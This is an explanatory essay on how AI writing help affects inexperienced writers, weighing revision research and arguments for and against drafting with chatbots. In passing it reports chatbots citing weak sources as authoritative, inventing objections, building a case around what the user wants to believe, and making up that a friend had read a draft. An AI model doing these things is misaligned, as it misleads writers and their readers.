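# AI writing help and inexperienced writers: why fluent text can hide thin ideas, and what happens to judgement

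## How writers learn to judge their own drafts

AI writing help is the use of language models, programs that generate text in reply to a request, to draft, correct or rewrite prose. With chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, almost anyone, including a person who has written very little, can get a smooth, well-organised page in seconds. Researchers and teachers disagree about how this affects inexperienced writers. Some hold that people learn to write, and to judge writing, only by drafting for themselves. Others think a good example on demand can teach more than struggling alone, and a third group thinks the effect depends on which part of the work the writer hands over. The dispute reflects worries that writers may mistake a smooth text for a well-thought-out one, and that they may lose the practice through which people learn to tell the difference.

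Writing is already one of the main things people do with chatbots. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which writing made up 24% of all messages and 40% of messages about work. About two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to existing text rather than for new text. In October 2025 the same researchers and the polling company Gallup asked 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 how they had used AI in the past month. Forty-five per cent had used it for writing, compared with 64% in place of Google, 35% to make images and 23% for help with mathematics. The survey is over a year old, so the share today may well be higher.

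The two-thirds figure matters most for what follows because someone who asks a chatbot to change a draft hands over some of the revising. Researchers have found some of the clearest differences between experienced and inexperienced writers in how they revise.

### Six terms

Suppose a resident is writing to ask the town council to improve a bus service and has two possible openings. The first reads, "Reliable public transport plays a vital role in connecting our community and supporting those who need it most." The second reads, "The 14 bus shud run till midnight on fridays because the late shift at the hospital ends at 11.30 and the last bus goes at 11."

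*Fluency* is how easily a text reads, regardless of what it says. The first opening is very fluent. *Polish* is surface quality: grammar, smooth sentences, tidy structure and suitable tone. Correcting "shud" and capitalising Friday would polish the second opening without changing its argument.

*Substance* is what a text claims and the facts and reasons it gives in support. The second opening makes a request and gives a reason for it, while the first contains hardly anything a councillor could act on. *Precision* is wording that commits the writer to one definite claim that a reader could check or dispute. "Till midnight on Fridays" is more precise than "later in the evening".

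*Taste* is the ability to recognise better and worse writing, often before you can say why. A reader who immediately prefers the second letter, despite its spelling, but can't yet explain why is using taste. *Editorial judgement* includes taste, but also the ability to find what is wrong with a draft, explain the problem, and decide what to cut, keep or change. A reader with editorial judgement would point out that the first opening never asks for anything, then cut it and start with the hospital shift.

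### Two accounts of composing

Much of the research on revision goes back to a paper that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. They divided composing into planning, translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing. Becker explains in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* that they also split reviewing into evaluating the text and changing it, and added a "monitor" that moves the writer between the processes. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, describes the theory as allowing any of the three processes to happen inside any other, so a writer can plan in mid-sentence and start revising before writing a word. The resident with the bus letter might type the time the shift ends, notice that the last bus leaves half an hour earlier, realise that this gap is the real complaint, and change the plan for the letter.

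In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later added working memory (what a person can hold in mind at once), transcription and motivation to the model, and removed the monitor, planning and reviewing as separate parts. The three-part cycle is best taken as a useful description of what writers do, since the mind may not be divided into the same three parts.

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia wanted to explain how inexperienced writers often produce passable essays while showing few signs of the planning and problem-solving that experts go through. In their 1987 book, they proposed that there are two ways of composing, which they called knowledge telling and knowledge transforming.

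In *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988) describe knowledge telling. The writer takes cues from the topic and the type of text (an opinion essay needs a position and some reasons), searches memory with those cues, checks that whatever comes up is suitable, and writes it down. What has been written then provides the next cue. Making the text coherent takes little extra effort, because the writer's memories already have some order and the genre supplies the rest. Long before chatbots, a writer on a familiar topic could produce a sensible, well-formed text this way while attending only to finding enough to say and a way to say it.

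Knowledge transforming takes more effort than knowledge telling. The writer works on two sets of problems together: what is true and consistent, and what the text has to do for its readers. A difficulty in one set becomes a task in the other. For instance, a writer looking for an example to strengthen an argument may find that the available ones don't quite support the belief, revise the belief, and end up with a different aim for the essay. Bereiter and colleagues think this movement between the two sets of problems explains why skilled writers so often report surprise at what they have written. Experts can use either method as the task requires, while novices are mostly limited to knowledge telling.

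To test the idea, Bereiter and colleagues asked 36 schoolchildren and six adults to think aloud while planning an essay on whether children should choose their own school subjects. Raters then graded each main point:

| Level | Kind of main point | Example |
|:---|:---|:---|
| 1 | Restates the topic, or is missing | Students should not choose |
| 2 | Extends or qualifies the topic | High-school students should choose, younger ones should not |
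| 3 | Makes a distinct point that could carry an argument | The amount of choice should grow with age |

Older writers took longer and reached more sophisticated points. Six kinds of planning move could explain the difference, including searching deliberately for a main point and checking whether all the ideas fitted together. In a second experiment, children in Grades 5 and 11 had to pick good paraphrases of a main point they had written. The younger children's choices and reasons suggested that they had never meant to make a main point.

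Six adult volunteers from an education course are a weak sample of skilled writers, and people of different ages differ in more than their writing. The grading scale is still useful. Every example in the table is grammatical and easy to read, so a reader checking for polish would pass them all. Only a reader looking for substance would see that the third offers an idea an essay could develop.

### What novices and experienced writers do to a draft

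In *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, Sommers (1980) compared twenty first-year university students with twenty journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays, rewrote each one twice, and discussed the changes in interviews. Sommers sorted the changes by type (deleting, substituting, adding, reordering) and by size, from a single word to the statement of a whole idea.

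The students in Sommers's study mainly swapped words. They worried about repetition but noticed only repeated words, so replacing them with synonyms could leave an essay making the same point twice. They stopped revising when the text no longer broke any rule they knew, and if the writing had come easily, they saw no reason to revise it. They could sense larger problems but had no method for fixing them. When Sommers asked why they hadn't changed more, they usually answered "I knew something larger was wrong", and then doubted that moving words around would help.

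The experienced writers treated a first draft as a scattered attempt to find out what they thought. In the next draft they looked for the shape of the argument, and after that they considered a reader who, in Sommers's phrase, "has yet to love their work". One writer distrusted any phrase that looked catchy and preferred to wait a day or two, until they were less fond of it. Another, writing about the energy crisis, replaced public examples with private ones because readers would be less inclined to dispute them. The experienced writers made changes at every level, including many to individual sentences, and a sense of the whole essay guided even the small ones.

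In a 1986 experiment that Becker summarises, Flower and colleagues studied how writers find faults. They planted problems in a coach's letter to a colleague about college sport, then asked students, teachers and professional writers to turn it into a handout for first-year students. The experts noticed only 58% of the problems, but 91% were gone from their finished versions. The researchers offered two explanations: experts who find one large problem stop looking for small ones, and experts who find very many problems decide that it is quicker to start again. The students missed more of the planted problems and introduced new ones.

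This led to a distinction between detecting a fault and diagnosing it. Detecting a fault means sensing that something is off, while diagnosing it means recognising what kind of problem it is, much as a chess master recognises a familiar pattern on the board. A writer who can diagnose the fault knows which repairs might work. One who has only detected it can still rewrite the passage and hope that fixes it. Experts sometimes choose to rewrite for good reasons, but novices tend to choose it because it looks easier, and then have to work out a new plan and new sentences at the same time.

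A chatbot takes away most of the work of diagnosing a draft, because a writer can ask it to "make this better" without knowing what is wrong. Sommers's students could have used one to get past the "something larger" that they couldn't name, without ever finding out what it was.

The ability to diagnose faults in a draft seems at least partly teachable, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better writing. Becker describes a study in which Bereiter and Scardamalia gave sixth- and twelfth-graders cards with comments such as "Hard to tell what the main point is" and asked them to match the cards to faults in essays. The cards improved the students' diagnoses. In another study, younger children used similar cards on their own sentences. Seventy-four per cent said the procedure made writing easier, but they couldn't explain their choice of card, and their revisions usually made the text no better.

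There are two reasons to be cautious about this research. First, it mostly compares different people at one time. Sommers did not follow her students over the years, so her study can't show that revising made anyone an experienced writer. Perhaps people who already enjoy revising are more likely to become editors. Second, *Revision Strategies of Basic and Competent Writers* found that weaker writers had the same revision strategies as competent ones but used some of them less. Their main obstacle seemed to be the difficulty of producing text. If that is right, a tool that makes text easier to produce might free some weak writers to use judgement they already have.

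### Taste before skill

People who do creative work for a living often describe learning as a long period of disappointment. The best-known version comes from Ira Glass, host and co-creator of the American radio programme *This American Life*, whose remarks on what Nieman Storyboard (2025) calls the "taste-talent gap" have inspired a genre of online videos. In the talk transcribed in The Marginalian's *The Taste Gap* (2014), Glass says that people go into creative work because they have good taste, and that for the first couple of years they can tell their own work falls short of it. Many give up at this point. He advises the others to produce a lot of work, with a deadline every week or month, until it matches their ambitions.

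In Glass's account, taste lets beginners see that their work is poor and keeps them dissatisfied enough to continue. Their assessment of their own work is also close to a competent judge's.

Glass's account doesn't fit everyone, because he is talking about people who chose creative work, and largely about those who stuck with it. A student with a compulsory essay, or someone applying for a warehouse job, may have no strong taste in prose and no plan to spend years developing one. Sommers's students fall in between, since they could feel when an essay was wrong but were content with one that had come easily.

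AI help can reverse Glass's order by giving beginners polished prose before they have developed the taste to judge it. Nothing on the page looks clumsy enough to disappoint them. This is an inference from Glass's account, which was not about AI, but the research on novices gives it some support. If students treat ease as a sign that a text is finished, a tool that makes every text easy will make every text seem finished. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, an economic analysis of AI in scholarly writing, Fourie makes the related argument that AI reduces the effort of producing text far more than the effort of deciding which text to keep. Fourie adds that novices tend to keep the first version of an idea they manage to write down, and may confuse fluency with fit because they do not yet know enough to recognise a bad fit.

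The reversal is not inevitable. A beginner who has read widely may be as disappointed with the chatbot's page as Glass's beginners were with their own, and may ask it to try again.

### Why a better draft is not evidence of learning

*Assisted performance* is the quality of a writer's work with AI available, and *unaided performance* is the quality of the same writer's work without it. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during help from learning, which they infer from what a person can do later, with less support and on a different task.

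*AI-mediated writing and durable learning* (Lan and Niu, 2026) gives an example from English as a foreign language. A learner writes that "online classes make students convenient", and a chatbot suggests that online classes are convenient because students can study from home. One learner who gets this correction notices that "convenient" can describe the classes but not the students, and uses the word correctly in a new sentence the next week. Another accepts the correction and moves on. Their drafts are now identical, so a marker could not tell from them which learner had learned anything. The second learner may even feel more capable than before, an illusion of mastery in which the writer mistakes the tool's skill for their own.

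A student who asks an AI tool to make a paragraph "more critical" might receive a counterargument about unequal internet access. The counterargument makes the paragraph stronger, but the student may not know why it helped or how to think of the next one. If the student's marks then rise, the cause could be understanding more, accepting corrections without examining them, or getting better at writing prompts.

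Writers may be learning even when the work is slow and awkward. Lan and Niu point to older experiments in which practice that felt smooth often left weaker lasting knowledge than practice that made people recall things from memory or produce their own answers. They expect explanations and questions about a draft to improve it more slowly than a full rewrite would, but to teach the writer more. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own, so that expectation still needs testing. They also accept help that removes a needless obstacle, as a dictionary does. They use the word "bypassing" only when learners hand over the operation they are meant to learn and don't attempt, evaluate or reconstruct it themselves.

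The usual test of learning is therefore to take the tool away and set a new task, preferably after a delay. This is somewhat artificial for spelling and grammar, since most people will have a chatbot to hand whenever they write. It is less so for editorial judgement, because a writer with a chatbot still has to decide whether to accept what it offers. The writer can ask the chatbot to critique its answer, but then has to judge the critique.

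## The view that writers must draft for themselves

Some editors, teachers and philosophers think that people learn to write, and to judge writing, only by finding the words themselves and sometimes getting stuck. They argue that polished prose is no longer good evidence of careful thought, and that people who don't draft never develop the judgement that drafting builds. Several of them use chatbots to find sources or criticise drafts, and object only when a chatbot composes the prose.

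### The mess as a warning

In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, the editor Mills (2026) says that if you try to write about something you don't understand, you produce a mess, and "it stays a mess until you sort out the underlying idea". The mess shows the writer that the idea isn't ready. Readers, in turn, have a reason to trust clear prose, since someone must have sorted out the idea first. A language model will write clearly about a vague idea, so writer and reader both lose the warning. Mills now stops reading much sooner when he suspects AI prose than when he sees typos or broken English.

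Mills describes three requests that people make of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The resident who was writing to the council about a bus might instead have only a feeling that the buses are bad.

The resident starts by asking Claude to put the idea into words. Claude writes clear paragraphs about reliability, isolation and the local economy, but the resident didn't choose the claims in them and couldn't say which matters most.

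Next the resident asks for citations. Mills says that if no good ones exist, Claude will find poor ones and link to them as if they were authoritative. The letter now cites evidence that played no part in forming the resident's opinion.

Last, the resident asks Claude to find flaws in the argument. According to Mills, when an argument is unclear enough, Claude makes up some "issues", and the writer adds a caveat for each or has Claude do it. The letter then looks as if its author had weighed the objections.

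The finished letter has claims, sources and caveats but, as Mills puts it, "no actual core of considered thought". If a councillor asked which bus to change first, the resident might have no answer.

Alastair Benn, deputy editor of Engelsberg Ideas, has also noticed the same thing about references. In *Resisting the seductions of AI fluency*, he reports that most of the pitches he receives clearly draw on language models, and that one of the subtler clues is a historical or cultural reference that the writer relied on a model to supply. Unconfident writers were borrowing authority long before chatbots made it quick, and Benn admits that early in his career he often thought it cleverer to find a quotation than to use his own words.

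Mills's complaints about weak citations and invented objections may become outdated as models improve, but his worry could still apply. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply to Mills written with Claude, defends the practice but describes a worse failure. Newer models can build a coherent case, with arguments and implications, around an idea that has drifted towards what the user would like to be true. This can happen even to someone who began with a real thesis. Better sources and more sensible objections would then make it harder to notice that the author had never tested the case.

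Mills also describes missing faults in AI writing himself. He had to revise the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy its reviewers, and the project's owner had encouraged him to use AI to meet the deadlines. He gave Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments, and the new abstract looked good when he skimmed it. He rewrote it from scratch anyway, and only then saw that Claude had included unnecessary points and stressed unimportant ones. He then showed Claude his own version, agreed with one of its two small criticisms, and fixed that problem in his own words.

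This is one editor's anecdote, and a slow second reading might have caught the same faults. But they were faults of selection and emphasis, the kind Sommers's students rarely dealt with in their own essays. If a professional editor can skim past them, a beginner probably will too.

### Finding the flaw by writing it out

The idea that writing exposes bad thinking is much older than chatbots. In 1985 the economist McCloskey, in *Economical Writing*, imagined an undergraduate protesting at a D+ for bad writing, on the grounds that the ideas were fine and only the style was at fault. McCloskey answered with a piece of economics. A production function is a formula for how much output a set of inputs will yield. The undergraduate was assuming that the one for scholarship looks like this:

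$$\text{scholarship} = f(\text{finding results}) + g(\text{writing them up})$$

McCloskey denied that working out ideas can be separated from writing them up, because "in writing up the details you will often uncover a flaw in the fundamentals". An economist who looks for the precise word for an obstacle to trade may end up with a different idea of what it is. If the two tasks were separate, a scholar could hand the writing to somebody else without affecting the ideas.

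Grunewald (2026) quotes an example from the editor Clara Collier in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*. Collier is turning an outline into prose and can't get a transition to work. Eventually she realises that the two points shouldn't be next to each other. She expects that a model given the same outline wouldn't consider whether the outline was bad. A writer could ask it to check, but would first have to suspect the outline, and Collier suspected hers because she had struggled with the transition.

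Grunewald asked a recent Claude model for a short paragraph on the smuggling of AI chips, a subject he knows well, and it seemed reasonable at first. When he read it closely, he objected to eight things. For example, the paragraph said the chips are easy to smuggle partly because they are small, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which are bulky, and relabel them as other goods. Grunewald thinks he would have missed most of the problems if he hadn't known the subject. He says that if he had written the paragraph himself, he couldn't have avoided noticing where he was confused.

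### How the practice disappears

A resident who sends the council a hollow letter hasn't necessarily lost any ability. To get from poor texts to poorer writers, the argument needs a longer chain:

1. The writer has a vague idea, such as that the buses should be better.
2. A chatbot turns it into a fluent draft.
3. The writer never has to struggle for a sentence, so nothing feels wrong.
4. Because nothing feels wrong, the writer doesn't look for a fault or diagnose one.
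5. The idea stays as it was. The writer never discovers that the real complaint is about the hospital shift.
6. The writer has had no practice in judging a draft, and begins the next letter no better at it.

*Delegating Before Learning* (Ren and Cho, 2026) gives some evidence for the middle of this chain. Ren and Cho interviewed twelve students at North American universities about the messages they send, and report a preliminary analysis of six of the interviews. The students sorted their correspondence into groups by recipient and channel, such as emails to one instructor. They used AI in 62 of the 80 groups with teaching or administrative staff, but in only 6 of the 30 with other students.

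When students write such an email unaided and are unsure of the format, they look for a template, a friend's message or an old email, and learn something new from it. When AI had written the email, students checked whether it looked like AI and whether it sounded like them. They deleted or replaced any sentence that failed. Some filled in real names and details and others sent the text unchanged, but nobody reworked a whole message. As Ren and Cho put it, a failed check "produces a deletion", so the student doesn't learn what would have fitted.

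The sample is tiny, and Ren and Cho deliberately modelled the heaviest use they saw. They based their model of unaided writing on students' recollections and Flower and Hayes's theory, and did not watch a second group write without AI. Students did name low confidence as a reason for using AI, but Ren and Cho acknowledge that they are inferring the next step, in which using AI keeps students' ability from growing and so leads them to use it again. Testing this would mean following students over time.

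*Procedural Collapse* (Kim and Mei, 2026) suggests that overloaded working memory, rather than laziness, may explain the missing diagnosis in step 4. Someone drafting by hand deals with the structure, each paragraph and any mismatch between them at different times. A chatbot delivers everything at once, so the writer has to check the argument, evidence, organisation and wording together. This can be more than working memory can hold, and the writer then checks only what is easiest to check, which is whether the text looks complete.

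Kim and Mei predict that writers will engage less with the text as the load on working memory rises, however motivated they are, though they have not tested this. If they are right, telling beginners to read the output carefully won't help much. But the problem would then be receiving a whole draft at once, and drafting every sentence themselves would be only one way for writers to avoid it.

### Producing sentences and reviewing them

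Samoilov's *And Yet, Defend Your Thoughts from AI Writing*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the missing practice in the most detail. When working out ideas, he accepts no AI prose, not even a suggested phrase. He allows it for work emails and translation, and he uses chatbots as a thesaurus and for feedback.

Samoilov sees drafting as thousands of tiny choices. These build an instinct for when an idea should take four lines instead of five, or when one vivid example would work better than a general description. In time, the instinct leads a writer to words that aren't on the page yet. He thinks someone who picks from a chatbot's options never develops it that far. Samoilov also warns against giving a chatbot bullet points to turn into prose. He argues that a writer who developed the points by hand would almost always end up with different and better ideas, even though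 the points look like condensed thought.

In discussion with readers, Samoilov drew comparisons with tennis and speaking Russian. Watching Roger Federer improves your game far less than spending the same time on court, Samoilov argued, because you can see everything he does right but not what it is like to produce those shots. Samoilov also understands Russian but can't speak it, and attributed this to following someone else's words being quite different from finding your own. Some readers replied that a good example can teach a great deal.

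Samoilov added the example of his mother, an immigrant who reads plenty of English literature and has a good sense of when it is well written. He asked why, if noticing faults were enough, she couldn't edit her own emails until they were good.

His question is fair, but the example also counts against his claim that taste and judgement develop only through writing. His mother seems to have acquired taste by reading, though she cannot produce good English herself. Ren and Cho similarly predict that heavy users of AI will still recognise a professional email that works but become less able to write one. The comparisons therefore make a good case that people need to practise writing to be able to produce sentences themselves, but a weaker case that they need to do so to develop taste. Experiments that compare generating with reading are a better guide to whether taste depends on writing.

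Reviewing may be a poor substitute for drafting, even for people with excellent taste. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees a "huge cognitive difference" between nodding along to a text and producing one. A reviewer can easily let an approximate word stand, but a writer facing a blank space has to look for a word and may find the right one.

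Many professional writers share this intuition. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI storytelling tool developed with working writers, one writer said that with certain skills "you only get better by doing it". Another was glad the tool hadn't existed in their childhood, because they would have been too tempted to rely on it. A few disagreed with holding back features to make learners struggle, and wanted students to decide for themselves. These writers all learned without a chatbot, so they can't know how they would have turned out with one.

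### Education as formation

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, place writing within a larger account of what education is for. They distinguish acquiring facts ("learning that") from acquiring skills ("learning how"), and argue that the first depends on the second. A student who can't interpret and assess a textbook won't learn much from it. People learn skills, including both surgery and constructing an argument, by watching others, practising, and getting feedback from someone more expert.

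They then explain why the people most enthusiastic about AI writing may misjudge its effect on beginners. Someone who already knows what they think can check whether a generated paragraph matches it. But people often find out what they think by choosing the words, so a student who has learned only to prompt is unlikely to know precisely what they want to say, and can't tell whether the AI has expressed their thought or "put words into their mouths". The enthusiasts learned to write before chatbots existed, so they can sometimes see when the output goes wrong, and they assume a student could too.

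Sparrow and Flenady believe education also forms a person. A good teacher shows students what it is like to care about getting something right, and students gain confidence when other people take their claims seriously and answer them. Their further claim that AI output is strictly meaningless, because a machine can't stand behind its words, is much more contentious, and the case for practice doesn't depend on it. They accept that language models are surprisingly good at suggesting improvements to writing.

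The security expert Bruce Schneier calls his students' writing assignments "gym tasks, not work tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He sets policy memos to exercise their critical thinking, not because the world needs more memos. The bus letter, by contrast, is a work task. If the council puts on a later bus, the resident may not care whether writing the letter taught them anything.

### Which premises need evidence

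Fourie treats the quality of a manuscript and the capability of its author as separate outcomes, and either can get worse without the other. An experienced writer in a hurry might publish a page with little substance and still be able to write a good one next week. A student might give a chatbot careful notes and receive a sound essay, but miss the practice of writing it. So editors' complaints about AI-written pitches are evidence about the pitches, but they don't establish whether the people who sent them are learning less.

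The claim about the text rests mainly on the premise that confused thinking used to show in the writing. Stafiniak doubts that it reliably did. He points out that academic philosophy has plenty of muddled thoughts in elegant prose and some original ideas in nearly unreadable prose. Deep knowledge can even make writing harder, since an expert has to put a web of connected ideas into a single sequence. The research on knowledge telling also gives reason to doubt the premise.

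A weaker version of Mills's argument still holds. A messy draft may mean that the idea is confused or only that writing is difficult, and a writer who goes straight to a chatbot never finds out which. It is still unclear how often fluent text misleads the person who asked for it, as opposed to the people who read it later.

The claim that writers learn by drafting for themselves assumes that beginners without a chatbot would work through the difficulty and learn from it. Sommers's students often gave up instead, so a chatbot might deprive writers like them of little learning. Stafiniak adds that without AI, people with demanding jobs would often write nothing, in which case the chatbot replaces no practice.

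The claim also assumes that drafting builds judgement better than spending the same time reading, editing or getting feedback. Samoilov has guessed that, for people who already write online, AI prevents at least 90 to 95% of the improvement they could have made. His figure isn't based on measurements, which would require testing how well people write without AI.

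## The view that AI help teaches by example and widens access

Others think beginners lose more by struggling alone than by seeing how someone else would express the same idea. Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, says that "Writers have always relied on external supports", including teachers, editors, style guides and the books they have read. An opponent quotes him in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*. On this view, a chatbot is another such support, and far easier to get than an editor. Defenders add that many users would otherwise write nothing, or would write in a second language that hides how good their ideas are.

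### Learning from a correction

A reader who disagreed with Samoilov in the comments on his essay gave two of the most detailed cases. In one, the reader had to summarise an article in about 200 words for a high-school English class. The draft came to about 250, and the reader complained to the teacher that everything in it was necessary. The teacher cut a couple of sentences by about half by striking out redundant words. She didn't explain why, and the reader didn't need her to, because the shorter sentences obviously worked just as well. The reader then found redundant words elsewhere and cut the summary to about 190.

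The teacher diagnosed the fault, and the pupil then found it in sentences the teacher hadn't touched. The pupil did more than accept a correction, although this happened within minutes and in the same piece of writing.

In the second case, the reader was writing about why a wait for a bus seems shorter if you forget you are waiting. One sentence said that the brain can apply "some of the same machinery" it uses for other tasks. The reader found this unclear and asked Claude for suggestions. Claude replied that the sentence packed in too much without enough set-up, offered three replacements and recommended the second. The reader thought all three were bad, and took this as a sign that the idea itself wasn't clear. A longer explanation of the brain's reward system would have distracted from the piece. The reader cut the sentence, and the passage was better without it.

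Samoilov thought the reader would have learned more by sitting and thinking. He noticed that all three suggestions used a comparison with "like", which a writer choosing between them could easily miss because every option had it. He pointed out that the reader had spotted the weak sentence before Claude mentioned it. He also argued that people tend to turn to AI when they are already tired, and so won't stay as sceptical as this reader was.

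The case shows that asking for AI prose can start a writer thinking. But the reader already had a good deal of editorial judgement, and a beginner might well have pasted in the second option. The reader also questioned the sentence because the suggestions were poor. A better model might have supplied a good replacement, which would have given the reader a better example to learn from but less reason to ask whether the passage needed the sentence.

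Samoilov conceded that examples can teach people to recognise a particular fault, such as a redundant word, or show them how to write more vividly. He also agreed that his absolute rule could "pull the ladder up from beginners". He now describes the rule as something to aspire to, and keeps it strict because he worries that people will use the harmless exceptions as cover for the harmful ones.

Samoilov still doubted that people learn much from whole rewrites. A good writer who redoes a paragraph may change the words, sentences and structure all at once, and a learner can't work out the thinking behind the changes. He compared this to copying a friend's workout at the gym. You learn the exercises, but not why your friend chose them or what to do when a machine is taken. The reader replied that a complete beginner may still do best to copy the workout first, because having done it makes later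 advice easier to use. Similarly, a learner who couldn't have written the new paragraph may still pick up one or two things from it.

Another commenter enjoys editing AI-written short stories and couldn't see how a little editing practice could be worse than none. Samoilov thought this use was almost entirely harmless. He objected to people letting a chatbot express ideas they can't yet express themselves.

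### Why beginners may need examples

Educational psychologists call a problem shown with its full solution a *worked example*. Fourie cites a 2006 paper by Paul Kirschner and colleagues for the claim that true beginners often learn more from worked examples than from attempting problems without guidance.

The usual explanation is that an unfamiliar problem can fill a beginner's working memory. The beginner has to keep the goal in mind, think of possible moves, try them, and remember which ones failed. This can leave no attention for noticing what kind of problem it is and why a move worked, so a beginner can reach the right answer and still have little idea how to solve the next problem. Reading a solution removes the search, so the learner can study each step and the reason for it. People who know the subject well need this less, and Fourie notes that help designed for novices can even hold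 experts back.

Sommers's students fit this account fairly well, since with another hour alone on a draft they might only have swapped in more synonyms. An example could have shown them a kind of change they hadn't thought of. Suppose the resident writing to the council leaves the request about the late bus until the third paragraph, and a chatbot moves it to the first line. By comparing the two versions, the resident might learn to begin the next letter with the request.

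There are two problems with applying the theory to chatbots. First, much of the early research used subjects such as algebra, where a problem has a right answer and a teacher can write out every step towards it, which nobody can do for a good essay. Second, a chatbot asked to improve a letter normally returns only the finished letter, without the steps that led to it. The teacher's crossings-out were closer to a worked example, because the pupil could see the old sentence, the new one and the single kind of change between them.

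### When the alternative is no text

Mills says that once your thinking is clear, "you can write the text yourself, and you should". Stafiniak thinks the choice is often between an AI-written text and none, and uses himself as an example. He had thought about the philosophy of mind for years alongside a full-time job, but most of his ideas stayed in notebook fragments. With Claude he can turn a few hours of conversation into an article, and he was publishing about one a day when he wrote his defence. The obstacles he describes have little to do with how well someone thinks. A writer may know exactly what to say and still spend an afternoon trying to word it, or half-remember a useful passage and be unable to find it again.

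Stafiniak acknowledges that some of the arguments, examples and citations in his articles come from Claude, and that he keeps them because they are interesting, even if he wouldn't have written them himself. He considers this closer to curating than to writing, and credits every article to Claude. Readers normally rely partly on wording to judge how strongly an author holds a view, and he accepts that this is hard when a model chose the words. As a remedy, he proposes saying which claims he would defend under pressure and which he is only trying out.

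The postscript that discusses this problem contains a small example of it. Claude wrote that Stafiniak's friend had raised the question of responsibility after reading a draft, and Stafiniak had to add a note that the friend had never seen the article.

He could catch that mistake because he knew what his friend had read. He also wrote poetry seriously for many years, and says his main contribution is sensing what is missing from Claude's drafts and pointing towards it. His experience is good evidence that AI can help people with plenty to say get it published, but much weaker evidence about beginners, who may not be able to tell what a draft has left out.

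Awomosu, in *Writing Was Never a Test of Who Could Think*, is more concerned with people whom readers have never heard from. According to the summary in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026), she sees AI less as a tool than as a medium that changes how people think and work. She cares much more about whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the analysis than about whether they used AI. By that standard, a letter that draws on the resident's knowledge of the hospital shift would pass even if a chatbot had written every sentence. The resident could write the letter about the "vital role" of public transport alone, and it would still fail.

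None of this requires the writer to learn anything. If an AI-written letter gets the resident a later bus service, the resident has still benefited. A resident who sends nothing doesn't get the service or any practice at writing.

### Writing in a second language

Fourie imagines a researcher who has good data and reads English easily but writes it slowly. In this hypothetical case, she takes three hours to write a page that would take a native speaker one, and reviewers still complain about her language. Fourie argues that a model that removes most of this difficulty makes her evidence easier to express but no better.

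Fourie uses a simple model to explain why such writers should gain most. Think of writing as a search through different versions of an argument. A writer has $B$ hours, and each version takes $c_v$ hours to produce and $c_s$ hours to check. The number of versions the writer can examine is

$$n = \frac{B}{c_v + c_s}$$

Suppose a native speaker takes an hour to draft a one-page version and a second-language writer takes three. Both researchers have twelve hours, and checking each version takes an hour. The native speaker can examine $12/(1+1) = 6$ versions and the second-language writer $12/(3+1) = 3$. If AI cuts the drafting time to half an hour for both, each can examine $12/(0.5+1) = 8$, which is two more than before for the native speaker and five more for the second-language writer.

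This assumes that both can judge an English draft equally well, and Fourie acknowledges that part of the gain disappears if they can't. A writer who misses a subtle difference in meaning may accept a smoother sentence that no longer says what she intended.

The language disadvantage itself seems to be real. Fourie cites a survey across eight countries by Amano and colleagues. It found that, among researchers with one publication in English, those from countries with moderate or low English proficiency were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to report a rejection over language.

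There is also some evidence that AI has made writing papers easier for scientists. Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI assistance in more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them. After scientists appeared to start using AI, their monthly output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the preprint site. Among scholars at Asian institutions whose names the researchers classified as Asian, output rose by about 89% on two of the three sites. Among scholars in English-speaking countries whose names they classified as Caucasian, it rose by 24% to 46%.

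Fourie warns against reading too much into these figures. AI detectors often flag text that second-language writers wrote without AI, which could distort the comparison between groups. The researchers also dated each scientist's use of AI from their first flagged paper. Since a month with many papers is more likely to include a flagged one, output can seem to rise after that date even if AI made no difference. The study counted papers, so it can't show whether the arguments in them improved.

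### Clear prose as a sign of clear thought

If good ideas can come in bad English, readers who judge thinking by its polish were already making mistakes. Fourie describes hiring and investment experiments by Cowgill and colleagues in which access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate at picking the stronger applicants. But it made evaluators more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because clumsy English had been hiding their ability. Stafiniak wants readers of philosophy to judge ideas directly by asking whether a theory is consistent, makes predictions and accounts for what it is meant to explain, though he admits that this is slower.

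Although Samoilov objects to writing with AI, he argues in an earlier essay, *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing*, that readers should reject a text for being bad, whoever or whatever produced it. A reader who dismisses a text for sounding like AI doesn't have to work out what is wrong with it, and so gets no practice in judging writing. Readers who hunt for em dashes will also accuse people who didn't use AI.

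Samoilov is also optimistic about future tools. He describes Loom, a program that a pseudonymous researcher called Janus designed in 2021. It can offer a dozen or more next sentences, and the writer picks one or goes back and tries another path. Used like this, he says, "AI becomes leverage on your judgment". Yet he ends by saying that he used no AI in the essay and handles AI "like poison".

His two essays are more consistent than they seem. The first is mainly advice to readers to trust their own taste, and the second is advice to writers, who in his view develop that taste by drafting. Leverage also depends on the writer's judgement. A practised writer can do a lot with twelve possible sentences, but a beginner who can't tell which is best gains much less. The essays still conflict somewhat, because in the first he praises Loom for giving writers more decisions in which to use their judgement.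 If it does, making those decisions should give a beginner at least some practice.

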